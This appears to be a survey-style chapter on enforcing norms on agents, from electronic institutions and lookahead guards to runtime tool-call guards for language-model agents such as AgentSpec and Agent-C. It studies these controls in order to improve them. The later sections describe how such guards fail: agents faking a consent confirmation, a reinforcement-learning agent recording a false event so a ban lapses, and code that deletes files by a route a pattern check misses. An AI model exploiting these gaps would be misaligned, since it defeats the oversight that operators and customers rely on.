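Reputation with rising penalties came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations of simulation and bad agent. Removing false reporters scored highest when bad agents were told to abuse the system, because they filed so many false reports that they were soon removed. With the specially trained chatbots, however, removing false reporters did worse than chance.

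The scores measure how accurately each system chose whom to remove, not whether the threat of removal made any agent more compliant, which is the purpose of a sanction. Even a correctly targeted sanction has little effect on an agent that ignores it, and the purchasing agents' response to fines varied greatly between models.

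## Blocking forbidden actions from outside the agent

A lock on the archive door keeps out a robot whether or not it tries to avoid fines or has accepted the ban, and nobody has to read the robot's plan library to install the lock. Regimentation therefore suits agents whose programs belong to someone else, and language-model agents, which have no plan library to search.

### Electronic institutions

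Electronic institutions put this idea into practice. They are computer-run settings, such as online auctions, where agents from different owners deal with one another under common rules. An institution cannot access the internal states of its agents, as Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum explain in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, so it cannot rewrite their goals to fit its norms. It can still limit what they do, as a web shop does when it ships nothing until the customer has agreed to pay by card.

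AMELI, a platform for running such institutions, pairs every agent with a "governor", a program that passes on only the actions the rules allow. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum compare this to electronic chess, where a player cannot move a rook diagonally.

They also describe two drawbacks. The designer has to know every permitted move in every situation beforehand, so the rules are hard to change. Blocking can also slow ordinary business. A postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by having the courier wait while the addressee opens and checks each parcel, but every addressee would then have to be at home. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, object that most existing institutions rely on such constraints and leave agents little autonomy. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that a hard constraint makes no exception for emergencies,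 so a locked door would also stop a robot carrying a defibrillator.

### What a guard has to do

A governor needs a way to decide which actions to pass on. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, study this decision mathematically. They represent a system as a set of states, with arrows showing which states can follow which. A history is the finite sequence of states so far, and a run is an endless sequence. A guard is a function from histories to sets of states:

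```
guard(history) = the next states it allows
```

A guard's decision depends on what has happened so far, so it can block a request now and allow the same request later, for example after a customer has logged in.

A norm in this framework describes whole runs, such as "the robot is never in the archive". Alechina and colleagues want a guard to have three properties:

1. Every run that it allows complies with the norm.
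2. It allows every run that complies with the norm.
3. It never deadlocks, meaning that it always allows at least one next state.

If a guard has all three properties, they call its enforcement perfect. Any one is easy to achieve alone. For example, a guard can stop every violation by blocking everything, or avoid interfering with compliant agents by blocking nothing.

### Why blocking the last step can be too late

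One of their examples has six states, which we can name after parts of the office building. Suppose a goods conveyor runs from the corridor through a hatch into the archive. Once on the conveyor, the robot can't get off or stop the belt.

```
corridor -> conveyor -> hatch -> archive -> archive -> ...
corridor -> lobby -> charger -> charger -> ...
```

The simplest guard for the archive ban checks only the robot's next state and blocks the move if that state is the archive. It therefore lets the robot move from the corridor to the conveyor, and from the conveyor to the hatch. At the hatch, the only possible next state is the archive, so the guard blocks the move and the system deadlocks. In a real building the result would be worse, because the belt would carry the robot into the archive even if the guard blocked the move.

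Looking further ahead moves the refusal to an earlier point:

| Steps the guard looks ahead | What can happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | The robot gets as far as the hatch, where the guard deadlocks |
| 2 | The robot gets onto the conveyor, where the guard deadlocks |
| 3 | The guard refuses the conveyor, and the robot goes to the lobby |

Three steps of look-ahead are enough here, but a longer conveyor would need more. Alechina and colleagues show that for some norms, the guard has to look as far ahead as the longest path through the system that never repeats a state.

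For a ban on a state, a designer can do most of this computation before the system starts. The list starts with only the archive, and the method keeps adding any state whose arrows all lead to states already on the list. The hatch goes on the list because it leads only to the archive, and then the conveyor because it leads only to the hatch. The corridor stays off because the robot can also go from there to the lobby. While the system is running, the guard only has to look one step ahead and refuse any state on the list. The time to prepare the list grows at most in proportion to the number of states multiplied by the number of arrows.

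If the corridor led only to the conveyor, it would go on the list too. No guard could then enforce the ban on a robot that started there, so someone would have to change the building.

The problem is easier if the agent can always stay where it is. Alechina and colleagues show that a one-step check then perfectly enforces a ban on a state, provided the agent starts in a state from which it can comply. A customer-service agent is roughly in this position, because it can decline a request and do nothing. Waiting is less safe when a norm has a deadline. For example, a robot that must switch a smoke detector back on within five minutes of switching it off will break the norm if it just waits.

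### Obligations without a deadline

Suppose the norm requires the robot to go to its charger eventually but sets no deadline. At each step the robot can wait in the corridor or go to the charger, where it then stays. This case has the same structure as another of Alechina and colleagues' examples, and no guard can enforce the norm perfectly.

If the guard always allows waiting, the robot can wait forever, which violates the norm. Limiting the wait enforces the norm but also blocks some behavior that would have complied. A guard that sends the robot to the charger at once prevents it from waiting one step and then going, and a guard that allows 100 steps of waiting prevents it from going after 101. Whatever limit the designer chooses, a higher one would still enforce the norm and block less.

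As with the seller's receipt, no finite history proves a violation. Alechina and colleagues prove that a guard can enforce such an obligation if the system makes compliance possible, but in general only by blocking some compliant behavior too. A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot must go within 100 steps, the guard can let it wait until the last moment when it can still comply, then block further waiting.

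Forbidding the robot to wait means forcing it to act. That is easy in the mathematical model, where something always happens next, but a physical guard, such as the library gate, cannot force anyone to act.

### Checking a guard in advance

Before starting the system, a designer would like to know that a guard will never deadlock. How hard this is to check depends on the guard's rule. If the rule refers only to facts about the next state, such as whether the robot is in the archive, the checking time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If the rule also contains a single reference to the past, such as "the customer has logged in at some point", the check needs only polynomial memory, but known methods can take exponential time. For rules that combine past and future freely, the best upper bound that Alechina and colleagues give is doubly exponential, so the time could grow like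 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is more than four billion when *n* is 5.

Checking that a guard enforces a given norm has the same upper limit, and is known to be hard even for fairly simple guards. These are worst-case results, and many practical rules are short.

The guard needs a complete map of the system's states and a perfect record of its history, which may be a bigger obstacle. A designer can supply both for a game of chess, but nobody has such a map for an agent that browses the web or runs arbitrary commands. The guards that developers now put on language-model agents mostly check each action individually.

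### AgentSpec

A language-model agent acts by writing a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments. A separate program carries out the call, so a guard placed between the agent and that program can check each call before it runs.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions, and an action to take if all the conditions are true. This rule is for a simulated household robot:

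```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check   !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A programmer supplies the condition as a function, which here checks a list of things that can safely get wet, such as houseplants. A rule can also prompt the user for approval, have the model reconsider, or substitute another action.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, with 58 programs between them, the agent had not written the flaw the instructions asked for. Excluding those, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, which fits the paper's claim of stopping more than 90% of unsafe executions. The rules did much worse on side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets through clues such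 as how long a program takes, flagging only 3 of 25 programs.

The researchers then reviewed the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. The false alarms did little harm in the experiment because a person decided whether each flagged program could run. If the rules had stopped the agent automatically, all 58 harmless programs would have been blocked.

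In the household tests, the robot without rules completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With the rules, it completed none in any of the ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rules for a self-driving system kept it within traffic law in every run of eight scenarios. The checks took a few milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a typical household or coding task. The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the same kinds of risk they tested, so the results provide little evidence about hazards that nobody had thought of.

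### Guards compiled from company policy

Companies usually write their rules in ordinary prose. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, use language models to turn these rules into guard code before the agent starts work. One step lists the rules that apply to each tool, with examples of requests that comply and requests that don't. A later step turns the examples into tests, writes a guard for each tool, and revises it until it passes the tests or the attempts run out.

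When the agent is about to call a tool, the guard receives the arguments and the conversation so far, and it can look up data such as the number of free seats. If the call breaks a rule, the guard blocks it and returns an explanation, and the agent has to choose again.

The method was tested on the airline part of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. In 22 of its 50 tasks, the customer asks for something that the policy forbids. The agent's average success rate on these tasks was 45.0% with the policy in its prompt and 68.5% with the guards. It succeeded in all ten attempts on 5 of the 22 tasks without guards and on 11 with them. Repeating the policy before each action, without blocking anything, raised the number of such tasks only from 5 to 6.

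The guards themselves contained mistakes, and because a guard of this kind gives the same answer every time, it repeats them. A researcher wrote 61 tests for the six tools that change data. Guards written by GPT-4.1 passed an average of 82% of the tests when people had prepared the list of rules and 75% when a model had. For the worst tool, the figure was 54%. The guards failed more often on requests they should have allowed, mainly because errors in the code stopped it before it could approve anything.

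Zwerdling and colleagues do not report how many lawful requests the guards blocked in conversation. They count 217 alerts without separating correct from false ones, and their 22 tasks cover only part of the benchmark. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a more balanced test, with 24 airline tasks in which the agent must refuse and 26 in which it must act, so a guard that refused everything would do badly on the second group.

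The method also checks only the calls an agent makes. If the policy entitles a customer to a cancellation but the agent never calls the cancellation tool, no guard runs and the violation goes undetected.

### A ban that begins after 24 hours

The airline's policy contains a good example of a norm with both an activation and an expiration condition. A customer can cancel any booking within 24 hours. After that, an economy booking without travel insurance cannot be canceled unless the airline cancels the flight. For such a booking, the three-part format gives:

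```
norm(hours_since_booking > 24, cancelled_by_airline(flight),
     prohibition(cancel_reservation))
```

A rule in AgentSpec's style could enforce it like this:

```
rule @late_cancellation
trigger cancel_reservation
check   booked_over_24_hours_ago
        is_economy
        !insured
        !cancelled_by_airline
enforce stop
end
```

Suppose a customer books an uninsured economy ticket at 10:00 on Monday, and the airline cancels the flight at 11:00 on Wednesday.

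| Time of the call | Over 24 hours? | Canceled by the airline? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:50 | No | No | Allowed |
| Tuesday 10:05 | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Wednesday 12:00 | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The guard checks the conditions on every call, so it doesn't have to remove anything when a ban begins or restore anything when it ends. Overlapping bans cause no trouble because each rule runs its own check and any one can block the call.

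The policy still leaves unclear whether its time limit applies to the customer's request or to the cancellation itself. The airline also requires the agent to get explicit confirmation before canceling. If the customer asks at 09:50 and confirms at 10:05, the guard blocks the call because it checks the time of the cancellation, though a human clerk might well have used the time of the request.

### Agent-C and the order of actions

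Some rules concern the order in which things happen. A shop's agent, for example, must establish who a customer is before looking up an order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for such rules. In simplified form, this one reads:

```
before(get_order_details(order),
       find_user_id_by_email(email),
       user_found == owner(order))
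```

The last line matters because a customer who has logged in correctly might still ask for someone else's order.

Agent-C keeps a log of every tool call, including its arguments, its output and any relevant data. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the log and translates the log and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, then checks whether some continuation of the log could still satisfy the rules. If so, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. After a limited number of failures, Agent-C records an error and lets the model continue. This keeps the agent from freezing, but the task may stay undone.

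Kamath and colleagues prove that if the log complies with the rules, it still complies after Agent-C's next tool call is added. They tested Agent-C on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. In the table, "success" counts only tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | Compliance alone | Compliance with Agent-C | Success alone | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
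| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The 100% figures are expected given the proof, since Agent-C issues only calls that satisfy its version of the policy. The success figures are more surprising, because blocking did not make the agents less useful. This is partly because a task completed by breaking a rule counted as a failure, so an agent that had to find a permitted way to complete the task could only gain.

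Kamath and colleagues also translated the policies into AgentSpec rules. With Qwen3-32B, these rules produced 84.1% compliance on retail tasks and 79.3% on airline tasks. The agent completed 38.7% of airline tasks with AgentSpec and 35.8% with Agent-C, so Agent-C's stricter guard may have prevented it from completing some. Kamath and colleagues did not report how many permitted calls Agent-C refused. Tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without any guard.

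In another 17 retail tasks, a simulated customer tried to get something forbidden, such as a refund to an account other than the one used for payment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the forbidden action in 29% of these tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

Agent-C does not model what the tools will allow later, so it can still approve a step that leaves the agent unable to comply, as in the conveyor example. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. The solver approves opening a file because a later call could close it, even if the file is faulty and will never close. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C detects that the file is still open and ends the session with an error. The proof that whole sessions comply covers only sessions that end without such an error.

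### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. A designer can subtract reward for each violation, but Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, points out that this doesn't guarantee what the agent has learned. Alcaraz adds a supervisor that uses explicit norms and their exceptions to judge whether an action is a violation, and feeds the judgment into training. People can read the norms, but the agent's conduct still depends on what it learns from the judgments. It may learn to game a norm instead of following it, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. A robot trained with the archive ban might discover that the ban lapses when the records show a collection, and learn to record a false collection. A guard that relied on the same records would then open the door.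 Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance and leaves formal guarantees for future work.

### When the written rule is not the intended one

A guard such as AgentSpec enforces a rule as written, even when the rule differs from what was intended. When Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, the model turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. Its rule for driving in fog or rain limited the car to 30 km/h only in the fast lane. Its rules for the coding agent caught 87% of risky programs that the model had not seen, but they sometimes protected only the files named in its examples and missed equally sensitive ones.

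More rigorous languages don't remove this problem. *LEANGUARD* (2026) expresses the policies of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, as 45 rules in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A model drafted the rules and people corrected them. The rules cover only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce, and two are stricter than the original text. A proof can show that software follows these rules, but people still have to judge whether the rules match the English policy.

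A correct refusal can also look like a mistake. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a guard with 16 rules for the τ²-bench airline. The guard gave the expected answer in 32 of 33 handwritten tests. In one live task, it refused a flight change that also appears in the benchmark's model solution. The model solution upgrades the ticket from basic economy before changing the flight. The agent tried to change the flight first, which the policy forbids. The refusal was therefore correct, but anyone who compared only the individual calls would have counted it as a false block.

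### Facts that the guard gets wrong

Moving the check outside the agent does not correct the information the check relies on. Suppose the building's records control the lock on the archive door. On the morning when the clerk logged the crate ten minutes late, the lock would have let the robot in at 10:05 because the records were out of date.

Agent-C's guarantee assumes that the data it reads are consistent and that no other process changes them. If a warehouse worker ships an order just after Agent-C confirms that it is pending, the agent may still cancel it.

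Some of the facts a guard relies on may come from the agent itself. For rules that require a customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which it calls to record that the customer has agreed. If the agent calls the tool without asking the customer, the log will still contain a confirmation and the guard will allow the next step. *PolicyGuard* has a second language model check the agent's actions against the conversation, which could catch a missing confirmation but makes the result depend on how that model interprets the conversation. In a separate set of tests, *LEANGUARD* takes the authority for each action from a trusted part of the application outside the agent, and requires a fresh, single-use confirmation for sensitive changes.

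### Actions that do not pass through the guard

A system can regiment only what it controls, and *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) warns that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. This is especially hard for agents that can run code. Wang, Poskitt and Sun give the example of detecting file deletion by searching a program for a call such as `os.system("rm")`, but that search would miss a program that deletes files with Python's own `shutil.rmtree`. *ActPlane* (2026) instead puts the check in the operating system, which handles a program's request to delete a file however the code is written. The rule must then describe files and processes, which makes it harder to connect with a policy about customers and refunds.

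*PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some necessary steps in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench use tools that only the customer can operate. A guard on the agent's tools has no control over those steps, even when the customer is following the agent's advice.

Physical states are harder still to control. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) points out that when a norm limits a physical state, a system can block forbidden commands but cannot rule out violations of the norm. If the archive must stay below 20 degrees to preserve its paper, a guard can refuse every command that would turn up the heating, but the room may still reach 25 degrees on a hot afternoon.
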